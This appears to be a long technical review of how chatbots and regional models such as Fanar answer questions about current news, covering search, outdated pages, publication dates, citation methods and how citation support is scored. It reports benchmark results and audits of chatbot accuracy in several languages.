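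A model also has no access to today's date unless its instructions include it. Without the date, it may add a year from its training text to the query, and the search engine will then favour pages from that year. Suzgun and colleagues avoided this by starting their questions with the date. Most users don't, which is one reason the chatbots may do worse in everyday use.

A rewrite can also preserve a user's mistake. Someone who hasn't heard about the reshuffle might ask what the health minister said yesterday but give the former minister's name. To test questions like this, the researchers changed one detail in real news questions, such as who did something or when, and added "insufficient information" as a sixth answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% on the normal questions to 19%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. Grok 4 fell from 96% to 70%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail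 64% of the time, and even Gemini 3 Pro, the best at noticing the changes, accepted it 20% of the time. This test used only 100 English questions per model.

Chatbots do much better with false claims already in circulation. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of answers about the US elections, no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time. Fact-checkers have often written about such claims, so a search will find a correction, but no one publishes corrections of an individual user's mistake, such as a mix-up about a minister's name.

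### Finding local news

Even a perfect query fails if the search engine hasn't indexed a page with the answer. Jordanian newspapers would cover a reshuffle at length, but a change of director at a provincial hospital might appear in one local outlet or none. Limiting the search to verified websites, as Fanar's Recency service did, helps keep out planted pages but also leaves fewer pages that might contain the answer.

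Publishers can also block AI companies' programs from their sites. The BBC does this. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. GPT-5 and Claude still got most questions right because other outlets had the same facts. If only one local newspaper had covered a story, no other outlet could supply them.

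The results by language suggest that search was weakest in Hindi. Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services, and every chatbot scored lowest on the Hindi questions. Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of English, so the large gap was specific to Hindi.

The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they often answered from English pages with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%, and the chatbots repeated the English figure. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions. The test itself probably widened the gap, because BBC Hindi ran more stories on local affairs, transport and education, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. All the searches also came from servers in the United States, where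 a search engine may favour English pages, and this probably widened the gap further.

A Russian test shows how much easier the task is when the right article is certain to be in the collection. *DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which can be renewed as the news changes. Programs collect articles from popular Russian news sites every day. Llama 3.3 70B extracts facts from them in the form subject, relation, object, such as "Ryan Otter, composed music for, *Trigger*". The system discards any fact already in Wikidata, a public database, on the assumption that the rest are new. Llama then turns the remaining facts into questions, and a filter removes those that two small models could answer without any documents.

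The final set has 150 questions of each of four types:

- Simple questions ask for one fact.
- Set questions need a list, such as all the projects that a composer worked on, which may be spread over several articles.
- Multi-hop questions link two facts. One example asks for the country of the company that sold 2,139 cars in 2023. The system must identify the company as FAW and then find that FAW is Chinese.
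- Conditional questions give two facts about someone and ask who it is.

The four embedding models in the test found a relevant document for 93.2% to 96.0% of the questions. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, where chatbots searched the open web, failed searches caused 48.8% of the chatbots' errors on Russian news. The two tests differ in many ways, but together they suggest that web coverage and ranking are a bigger obstacle than matching a Russian question to a Russian article.

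*DRAGOn* also provides some evidence in favor of regional models. Chernogorskii and colleagues paired six language models with each of the four retrievers, and another language model rated the results from 0 to 1.

| Model | With FRIDA, a Russian embedding model | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruadapt Qwen 32B, adapted for Russian | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
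| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The judge, a model trained to assess Russian text, scored Ruadapt Qwen highest with all four retrievers, but it may have given higher scores for better Russian as well as better facts. Ruadapt never beat Gemma 3 27B on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. With the better retriever, Gemma scored 0.26 on one version of ROUGE and Ruadapt 0.25. However, ROUGE gives lower scores to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Human reviewers also found that 20% to 24% of the questions had more than one acceptable answer.

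Changing the retriever raised Ruadapt's score by 0.10, about as much as switching from Gemma to Ruadapt did, even though the two retrievers' success rates differ by less than three points. The success rate only measures whether a retriever finds one relevant document, but set questions can require several, and the better retriever may have found more of them.

### When an old page outranks a new one

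*DRAGOn* keeps only the newest version of each article, so its test involves little choice between old and new information. The search for Jordan's health minister depends on that choice, because there may be hundreds of pages naming the old minister for every page naming the new one, and all of them match the query equally well.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of outdated pages. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used a small language model to pick out the edits that changed a fact. A larger model then wrote a question for each change, with the current answer and the outdated one. This produced 96,124 questions and a collection of 219,463 documents that includes old and new versions of the articles. They ran their tests on a sample of 10,000 questions.

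Their search engine used BM25, which ignores dates. For 87.1% of the questions, the first five results included a document with the current answer, and for 88.4% they included one with the outdated answer. To favour newer documents, the team multiplied the scores by a Gaussian decay function, which typically has this form:

weight = exp(−a² / 2σ²)

Here a is the document's age and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. With σ set to 30 days, for example, a 30-day-old document keeps 61% of its score, a 60-day-old document keeps 14%, and a 90-day-old document keeps about 1%.

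With the decay, outdated documents appeared in the top five for 49.5% of the questions, a large improvement. But the share of questions with a current document in the top five also fell, to 70.2%, because the formula penalises old pages whether or not their facts have changed. If Jordan's health minister had been in office for two years, the announcement of the appointment would still be correct, but the decay would push it down the ranking. A single decay setting can't suit questions about both ministers and the weather, so a system should choose the setting by the type of question.

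Embeddings and rerankers didn't solve the problem either. BGE-M3 put a current passage in its top five for 73.1% of the questions and an outdated one for 55.1%. Adding a reranker raised these figures to 77.5% and 56.8%. Rerankers favor passages that answer the question, including outdated passages whose answers are wrong.

The language model then has to choose between the passages. Ouyang and colleagues gave three models a passage with the current answer, two irrelevant passages and, in most runs, an outdated one. They also gave the models the current date and the date of each passage, and told them to prefer the most recent information. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and answers such as "I don't know" count as zero.

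| Passages and their order | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outdated passage | 88.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| One outdated passage, most relevant first | 66.2 | 49.1 | 33.8 |
| One outdated passage, newest first | 78.6 | 44.4 | 4.9 |
| One outdated passage, oldest first | 54.4 | 41.6 | 48.3 |

One outdated passage lowered the 70B model's score by 22.5 points and the two small models' scores by 35 and 39 points. Irrelevant passages did far less harm. The 70B model still scored 88.0 when the researchers gave it six irrelevant passages and no outdated one. Fanar Prime, with 9B parameters, is close in size to the models whose scores fell most.

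The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect depended on the model. Putting the newest first helped Llama 70B but reduced Qwen's score to almost zero, apparently because Qwen relied more on the last passage. Developers therefore need to test the order with their own model, and again when they replace the model.

When the search found only outdated passages, the models usually gave the old answer with confidence. They more often answered "I don't know" when it found no relevant passages. A page from last year can therefore mislead the user in Amman more than finding no page would.

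These results probably exaggerate the problem for search engines on the open web, because the outdated documents were earlier versions of the same articles, with almost the same wording. The language models also date from 2024. In the 2026 test of commercial chatbots, confused dates and outdated information caused only 1.8% of the errors, although Suzgun and colleagues think the true share is higher, since many such mistakes were classified under related sources with different details.

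### Publication dates and event dates

Suppose a health minister opened a clinic last month and has since been replaced in a reshuffle. Today a newspaper publishes an article about the opening that names the former minister as "the health minister". A system that sorts by publication date will rank this article above the announcement of the reshuffle, and the model's answer may then name the former minister as the current one.

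Suzgun and colleagues saw several versions of this mistake. Chatbots gave an article's publication date as the date of the event, and confused the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it. Ouyang and colleagues used the date of last modification in their prompts, but that date is even less reliable on the web, where correcting a spelling mistake can make a ten-year-old page look new.

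Developers can reduce these errors by storing the publication date separately from the dates mentioned in the text and giving both to the model. For office-holders, they can also have the system check an official list, such as the one on the cabinet's website. The answer can include the date of its source, as in "According to a government statement of 4 May", so that a reader in June can judge how much could have changed since then.

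### Who decides to search in Fanar 2.0

The first version of Fanar had Recency, Biography and Attribution services. Abbas and colleagues list only Recency as retained in Fanar 2.0, and they don't explain the choice in that list. A separate Biography service may no longer have been worth maintaining, because a larger model stores more facts about famous people and the Recency service can look up the rest.

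The new version also introduced tool calling. Developers give the model descriptions of the tools it can use, such as a translator. The model can then answer directly or write a structured request that names a tool and gives its input. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then answers or makes another request.

If web search is one of the tools, the model that writes the answer decides when to search, instead of the classifier. When the first results are about Egypt's health minister, the model can add "Jordan" and search again, whereas Fanar's first pipeline, as its developers describe it, searched once. But the model has to recognise when its own knowledge may be out of date. Its weights may give the old minister's name a very high probability, with no indication of when that name stops being correct. A separate classifier is easier to test, and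 developers can make it trigger a search for every question about an office-holder.

Fanar 2.0 may use both methods. The introduction to the 2026 report lists translation, speech, image generation and Islamic knowledge lookup as services the model can call, but doesn't mention web search. A redesigned orchestrator, the component that directs questions to services, still sorts them by intent, so it probably decides when to use the Recency service. Before sorting a question, it performs "context reconstruction", which presumably fills in what a follow-up such as "And who had the job before?" leaves out. That could supply the missing country in the example if the user had mentioned Jordan earlier.

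### Audits by broadcasters and fact-checkers

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that the broadcasters had given the chatbots access to their content, so the problems can't be due to blocked pages.

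One product accounts for much of the headline figure. Tech Brew (2025) gives the results for each:

| Chatbot | Answers with a significant issue | Answers with a sourcing problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the average share of answers with a significant issue would be about 34%. Gemini's main fault was missing or wrong attribution, which is serious for a news service but different from getting the facts wrong. Some answers also contained factual mistakes. Perplexity, for example, said surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it.

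The headline figures in the EBU and BBC study combine all 14 languages, so they don't show whether smaller languages did worse. The BBC-based test of February 2026 is more useful for that question because it shows a gap between Hindi and the other languages. The EBU and BBC study also tested global products, so it is only indirect evidence about regional models such as Fanar or PLLuM. Its results describe the chatbots of 2025, because the companies have since replaced the versions that the journalists used.

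Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since tested newer chatbots on civic facts. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They rated the answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. To do well on timeliness, a chatbot had to give current information and recognise when its knowledge might be out of date.

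The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Several also presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. As with the health minister question, the right answer depends on a place that the user didn't mention. This problem is likely to be common in regional models, because their languages are often spoken in several countries. For example, the same Arabic question about voting or benefits has a different answer in each country.

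Some answers also changed from one day to the next even though the facts had not. A single test may therefore give a lucky or unlucky result, so developers should repeat questions about changing facts on several different days.

### Whether newer systems do better

Newer systems are better at finding short, specific facts. When researchers introduced RealTimeQA, a weekly English news quiz for AI systems, in 2022, the best systems got about 60% right. By 2024 the best scores were in the low 80s, according to Suzgun and colleagues. In their own test in February 2026, the best chatbots reached about 95% on news from the same day. The tests aren't identical, but the newer one used fresher news and more languages, so the improvement is probably real.

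Much of that 95% depends on having options to choose from. On one day in April 2026, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the five options. Across the six chatbots, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without them. The test without options is closer to what a user would experience, although the questions asked for exact details that many users wouldn't need, such as the number of detainees a spokesman gave.

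Audits of longer answers are less encouraging. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, described a September study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. In October, a study of seven chatbots and AI search products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's coverage of that study, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed some of the findings.

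The studies counted different things, so the falling figures don't prove that chatbots improved between May and October. A long answer has more room for errors than a short one, and an incomplete answer isn't necessarily false. The differences between products are more informative. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. All three can search the web, so a search step alone doesn't make answers current.

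None of these audits included a regional model. The nearest comparison is by size. GPT-4o mini, the smallest and oldest chatbot in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, answered 69.0% of the questions correctly over the two weeks. Its score fell by 22 points in the April test when the answer options were removed, while Grok 4's fell by 13. In *HoH*, smaller models were also worse at ignoring outdated passages. A regional model with the same search engine as a commercial chatbot would therefore probably give more outdated answers, unless its developers can compensate with better local sources, such as official lists of office-holders.

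## Attaching sources to an answer

To check an answer, a reader needs to know which document supports it. Abbas and colleagues describe three ways for a system to cite a source. The model can cite from memory, answer from retrieved passages and cite those, or answer first and leave a second step to find evidence and revise the answer. The question "What is the length of the river Nile?", from their 2025 report on Fanar, can illustrate all three. The usual figure is about 6,650 kilometres, but suppose a model without documents would write 6,950.

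| Method | What happens with the Nile question | Main cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cite from memory | The model writes 6,950 and the title of a page, both from its weights | Almost nothing per question | The page doesn't exist or doesn't give the length |
| Answer from passages | A search returns five numbered passages, and the model writes "6,650 kilometres [2]" | One search and a much longer input | The number points to the wrong passage, or is missing |
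| Answer, then revise | The model writes 6,950, and a second step finds a page with 6,650 and corrects the figure | Several searches and extra runs of the model | A misleading page replaces a correct claim, or an unsupported claim stays in |

### Citing from memory

*CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies in which chatbots invented 86% to 91% of the references they gave from memory. Of the genuine references, 24% to 46% did not fit the claims they were cited for.

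The researchers also tested GPT-4.1, a much newer model, without search. On questions about scientific papers, its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy (with GPT-4.1 itself as the judge), but practically none of its citations named the right paper. Its citations were better on questions with sources in Wikipedia, where 23% supported the claim. Wikipedia titles are easier to guess because they are usually the name of the subject. A model may therefore cite the article "Nile" correctly but invent the title of a Polish decree on funeral allowances.

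### Answering from numbered passages

In the second method, the system numbers the retrieved passages and instructs the model to put the right number after each claim. PLLuM's assistant for public administration uses this method. *C²-Cite* (2026), which presents a training method for such citations, calls the approach efficient because the model writes the answer and its citations in one pass. But the result depends on how precisely the model follows the format in its instructions. The model can copy the figure 6,650 from passage 2 but cite passage 4, which only mentions the river.

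The passages also make the input longer. Huang and colleagues estimate that a typical system of this kind processes about 130 times as many input tokens per question as a model that cites from memory.

### Answering first and revising

The third method comes from Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, short for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision". It works on text from any model. The researchers used Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, for most of the steps:

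1. PaLM reads the answer and writes questions about its claims, such as "How long is the Nile?" It does this three times, and the program keeps all the different questions.
2. Google Search returns five pages for each question. A program cuts them into snippets of four sentences, and a smaller model picks the most relevant snippet.
3. PaLM decides whether the answer and the snippet agree on that question.
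4. If they disagree, PaLM edits the answer as lightly as it can. The program rejects edits of more than 50 characters or more than half the original text.
5. The program attaches up to five snippets as evidence.

With six questions, the method requires 30 web pages and at least nine runs of PaLM, plus one for every edit. Gao and colleagues list the amount of computing among its limitations.

Searching with questions helps avoid confirmation bias. One draft said that California produces the most peaches in the United States. When the researchers searched for that sentence, they found an article that repeated the claim. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

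Human annotators found that, after revision, the share of sentences the evidence fully supported rose from 35.4% to 43.4% for PaLM's answers to general factual questions, and from 13.2% to 28.3% for a chatbot's replies. The revised text kept the original intent in at least 90% of cases. An older editing system reached 48.3% on the factual questions but preserved the intent of only 16% of the answers, often because it cut them to one sentence.

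More than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's revision. The system tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, so a reader may wrongly assume that the list of sources covers the whole answer. It can also introduce errors. One draft correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, but RARR found a page advertising reruns on MeTV and replaced NBC with MeTV. In another case, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left in the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still depend on the pages that the search finds.

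### Citing during or after writing

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations to a finished draft. Nearly all the methods used Llama 3.1 8B, so the results are relevant to small regional models. The table gives the results for the versions with ordinary search. Correctness combines citation precision and recall in one score from 0 to 1.

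| Test | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after | Seconds, during | Seconds, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE (general questions) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

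Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written when mistakes could have serious consequences, mainly because this gives higher coverage. Two human annotators found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers cited this way, compared with 69% when the model cited while writing. Citations that were fabricated or came from outside the collection were common with both approaches, at 37% and 41%.

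The case for the paper's recommendation is weaker than it looks. The human ratings average over all the methods, including some without search. With the same kind of search, citing afterwards scored lower for correctness on two tests and about the same on the other two. Coverage is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines both coverage and recall as the share of the reference citations that appear in the output, yet reports very different figures for them. On ALCE, adding citations without search scored 0.88 for correctness, compared with 0.34 with search, which suggests a problem with the test. A team choosing between the two approaches should run its own comparison.

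### Fanar's attribution service

Fanar's developers had a different reason for adding sources after the answer was generated. They didn't want to modify the Fanar models directly, because that might change how the models answer and affect work that depends on them, such as evaluation and safety guardrails. Abbas and colleagues therefore made attribution a separate service that users could turn on, based on RARR's method of research followed by revision.

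The service took the user's question and Fanar's finished answer and retrieved the most relevant documents from a collection of factual material, such as Wikipedia articles and entries from Data Commons, a Google project that gathers public statistics. A language model then revised the answer and added references. It was told to make the answer consistent with the evidence but change as little else as possible, including the style and structure. In the Nile example, it would replace 6,950 with 6,650 and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

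Unlike RARR, which searched the whole web, Fanar's service searched a chosen collection. This lowers the risk of using a misleading page like the one about MeTV, but the service can't check a claim that its collection doesn't cover. That is a serious limit for local subjects in Arabic, because Arabic Wikipedia is so small. Abbas and colleagues give no accuracy figures in their description of the service, so it isn't clear how often it corrected an error or introduced one.

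The institute also planned to use attribution to pay publishers. Through a parallel project called TokenX, subscribing companies would pay a publisher whenever they used its content to support an answer. The aim was to keep pages open to everyone and encourage people to write more in Arabic.

The developers don't list the attribution service among those retained in Fanar 2.0. Their 2026 report lists a new measure against false statements, "self-verification traces", in which the model checks its own answer. This may catch errors, but it doesn't give the reader a source document.

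### Correct and faithful citations

If a system finds its citations after writing an answer, payments like TokenX's will go to publishers whose pages agree with the answer, whether or not the model learned anything from them.

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls it faithful if the model also drew on the retrieved document to make the claim. Suppose a model learned in training that the Nile is 6,650 kilometres long, writes that figure from memory and then cites a retrieved passage because the same number appears there. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the paper calls this post-rationalisation.

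A correct citation may be enough for a reader who checks a single answer. Faithfulness matters more when documents change. If PLLuM's assistant gives the funeral allowance from memory and cites a page that happens to agree, it will pass every test until the government raises the amount. It may then repeat the old figure and cite the new page. Faithfulness also matters in law and medicine, where many readers can't judge the source themselves and rely on the system having used it.

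Wallat and colleagues consider citations unfaithful by design if they are added after the answer is written. That is true of claims that the second step leaves unchanged, but if RARR replaces 6,950 with 6,650 because of a snippet, the new figure comes from the source.

The experiment tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The researchers gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor Penguin", pasted it at the end of a different document and ran the question again. The phrase alone gave no information about penguins, so a faithful model should not have cited that document for it.

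| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
| --- | --- |
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model hadn't cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness overstates the result. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, and normal collections don't contain such documents. The model could also have taken the answer from the original passage and cited both. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ chooses citations partly by matching words, but weaker evidence that it answered from memory. It tested one model on questions in English.

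### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the process inside a model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. In both cases the model wrote the answer. After it, the model could either open a citation with a bracket or end the sentence with a full stop.

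The researchers then used a technique called activation patching. They copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how much the preference for the bracket changed. If copying a component's values from the first run into the second makes a citation more likely, that component contributes to the decision.

No single component appears to decide whether the model cites a source. The early layers detect that a name in the question, here "Uganda", also appears in the document. Many components in the middle layers process this signal, and later ones use it to make a citation bracket more likely. Disrupting one middle component removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single component usually brought back only 10% to 30%.

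A match between names apparently influenced the model's decision to cite a document more than its internal representation of the answer did, which fits the results for Command R+. That representation wasn't among the strongest influences, although it should have had a strong influence if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

When the researchers strengthened the components that favour citing, multiplying their output by 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed. Weakening the components on which citing depends removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations. Strengthening components helped much less on harder questions that require several documents. At the best setting, the number of fully correct answers with exactly the right citations rose from 4 to 124, out of 6,808.

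Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model with short prompts. They didn't trace how the model produces the answer itself, so they can't say how often the answer came from memory. The prompts were in English, where a name usually has one spelling. In Polish, names change with grammar, and in Arabic a foreign name can have several spellings. If other models rely on the same kind of match, they may miss more citations in these languages.

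### Training a model to cite

Developers can also train a model to choose better citations. In Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, the model scores its own citations, so the method needs no human labels. A program numbers every sentence in the documents, and the model writes sentence numbers after each statement. The reward for citing a set of sentences E is

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

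where r is the statement and C is all the documents. The reward is high if the model would probably write the statement from the cited sentences alone and probably wouldn't write it without them. Suppose the probability of "The Nile is 6,650 kilometres long" is 0.60 with only the cited sentence and 0.05 with everything else. The reward, using natural logarithms, is ln(0.60 / 0.05), or about 2.5. If the model already knows the length, the second probability might be 0.40, and the reward falls to about 0.4. The method therefore favours sources that the model actually depends on, but gives a weak signal for well-known facts.

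The researchers started with an 8B model already trained to cite sources. For each statement, the model proposed ten sets of citations, and the program kept the one with the highest reward. They then used 2,000 pairs of documents and questions to train the model to prefer the better citations.

| System | Citation F1 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 65.6 |
| Original 8B model | 73.8 |
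| Choosing the best of ten | 77.5 |
| Training on the preferred citations | 77.9 |
| Both | 79.1 |

Citation F1 combines citation precision and recall, as judged here by GPT-4o. Preference training barely changed the accuracy of the answers, which went from 69.6 to 69.8. Because better citations tended to be slightly longer, the model learned to cite more text instead of better text until the researchers corrected for length.

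Chuang and colleagues also tried replacing the original citation training with automatically labelled examples, which would suit languages without labelled data. Citation F1 reached 71.5, but answer accuracy fell from 71.7 to 64.6 after the first stage of training, probably because the examples included no general instruction data. Fanar's developers wanted to avoid this kind of side effect.

*CitePretrain* trains models to cite from memory. The simplest version adds each document's title to the end of its text during continued pre-training. A better version, Active Indexing, also creates two kinds of questions and answers. In one, the model is given a title and must state facts from that document. In the other, it writes facts drawn from several documents and must name the right titles. When answering, the model can cite only titles from a list of real documents, so it can't invent a source.

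| Sources | Citation precision, titles only | Citation precision, Active Indexing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

These results are for Qwen 2.5 7B. The gains are large, but about two thirds of the citations were wrong even in the best case. The training also required 2.75 billion tokens of synthetic text, seven times as much as the original documents, and new documents would require more training. Memory is therefore a poor main source of citations for recent facts, though it may be useful as a backup. Huang and colleagues found that citing from memory worked better than citing retrieved documents when the search was poor, and that combining the two generally worked best.

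*SelfCite* was tested in English and Chinese, and *CitePretrain* in English. Neither study included Arabic, Polish or a Southeast Asian language. SelfCite's reward requires only the model's own probabilities, so developers could apply it in other languages, but they would have to test whether the gains carry over.

### What to show the reader

A system can cite sources after each sentence or list them at the end of the answer. A list is enough for a short answer, such as the length of the Nile. In a longer answer, a list leaves the reader to work out which source supports which claim, so a citation after each sentence is usually better. The position of citations matters more than their number. In one answer, Command R+ cited sources for the words "novel" and "the choice", which came from the question or added little, but not for "three months", the fact the user had asked for.

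Readers can check an answer much faster if it quotes the supporting sentence than if it links to a long passage. A link to a full-length passage from Fanar's first Islamic index, for example, would leave them several pages to search. Models can misquote, so it is safer to have the model write a sentence number, as in SelfCite, and let a program copy that sentence from the stored document. This also saves tokens, which is especially useful in languages such as Khmer, where the same text takes more of them. If the model writes the quotation, a program can compare it with the original character by character, which is particularly important for verses of the Qur'an.

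The best source may be in a language that the reader doesn't know. If Fanar answers an Arabic question from an English page, many readers won't understand an exact quotation, and a translation may introduce an error. The system can show the original sentence with a translation below it and label the translation as its own. Where an equally good Arabic source exists, the system should cite that instead, because the reader can check it without a translation. Any automatic check of a quotation has to use the original sentence, since even a correct translation won't match the stored text.

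## Scoring whether the sources support the answer

Developers who want to know whether a new version of their system cites better than the old one have to check thousands of citations against their sources. Journalists rated sources by hand for the EBU and BBC study of chatbots, but few teams can repeat that after every change. Researchers have therefore written exact rules for what counts as support and built programs to apply them.

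### The "according to" test

Most of these rules start from a definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is attributable to identified sources if the system supplies a source P and an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

If someone asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies "he was 25 years old", nobody can check that sentence by itself because "he" could be anyone. The annotators therefore first decide whether the sentence makes sense in the conversation. If it does, they compare its full meaning with the source. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the answer, even though the reader has to subtract one date from the other.

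The definition also specifies a time, because a source can support a sentence such as "He died over 15 years ago" in one year and not in another. It is harder to specify what background knowledge the reader has. A passage with the running times of three films supports a total running time for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those three films make up the trilogy.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not assess whether the source is true or of good quality. An answer copied from an outdated page passes their test, and so does a correct citation that the model added without using the source.

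### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this test into two scores for a set of English questions called ALCE. They treat each sentence of an answer as one statement. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the text P entails the sentence s, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

recall(s) = 1 if s has a citation and φ(all passages cited for s, s) = 1, otherwise 0

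citation recall = Σ recall(s) / number of sentences

Precision looks at each citation c. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without c:

c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages cited for s, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, otherwise 0

citation precision = Σ precision(c) / number of citations

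Here is an invented answer about the Polish funeral allowance, with three sentences and four citations.

| Sentence | Cited passage | What the passage contains | Recall of the sentence | Precision of the citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The allowance is 4,000 złoty. | 1 | The amount | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | Who can apply | | 0 |
| Relatives who shared the costs divide it in proportion to what they paid. | 3 | The rule for dividing it | 1 | 1 |
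| They must apply within 12 months. | 4 | A list of documents to bring | 0 | 0 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and citation precision is 2/4, or 0.50. The deadline may be correct, but passage 4 doesn't support it. If the opening sentence had included both the allowance of 4,000 złoty and a sister's right to claim it, both passages would have been needed to support it, and both citations would have counted.

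Other tests score the same answer differently, so a citation score is hard to interpret without its definition. Many of these tests belong to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly event at which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has teams run their systems on the same questions. In its 2024 RAG track, assessors judged only the first citation in each sentence, giving it 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*). The funeral answer would score 0.67 for both precision and recall. The 2025 multilingual track counts a sentence as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it. Under that rule, the score would fall to 0.33 because passage 2 does not fully support the opening sentence.

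A support score also needs a measure of correctness beside it. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the beginning of the top search result and citing it, whether or not it answered the question. Citation scores can also fall sharply while correctness barely changes. When ChatGPT answered one set of ALCE questions without documents and a program added citations afterwards, correctness was 38.3, compared with 40.4 when ChatGPT was given five passages, but citation recall was 26.7 instead of 73.6.

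### Entailment models and AI judges

ALCE computes φ with an entailment model of 11 billion parameters, which reads a passage and a sentence and outputs 1 if the passage supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Developers train such models on large sets of sentence pairs that people have labelled. ALCE's model agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision. It does worse on precision partly because it has no label for partial support.

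A model that checks whether sources support an answer becomes less trustworthy once developers also use it to improve a system. In an ALCE experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. The automatic score rose 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but the score from human annotators rose only 4.6 points. Some of the chosen answers had apparently scored well because the model misjudged them, so a team should score its system with a different program from the one that picks the answers.

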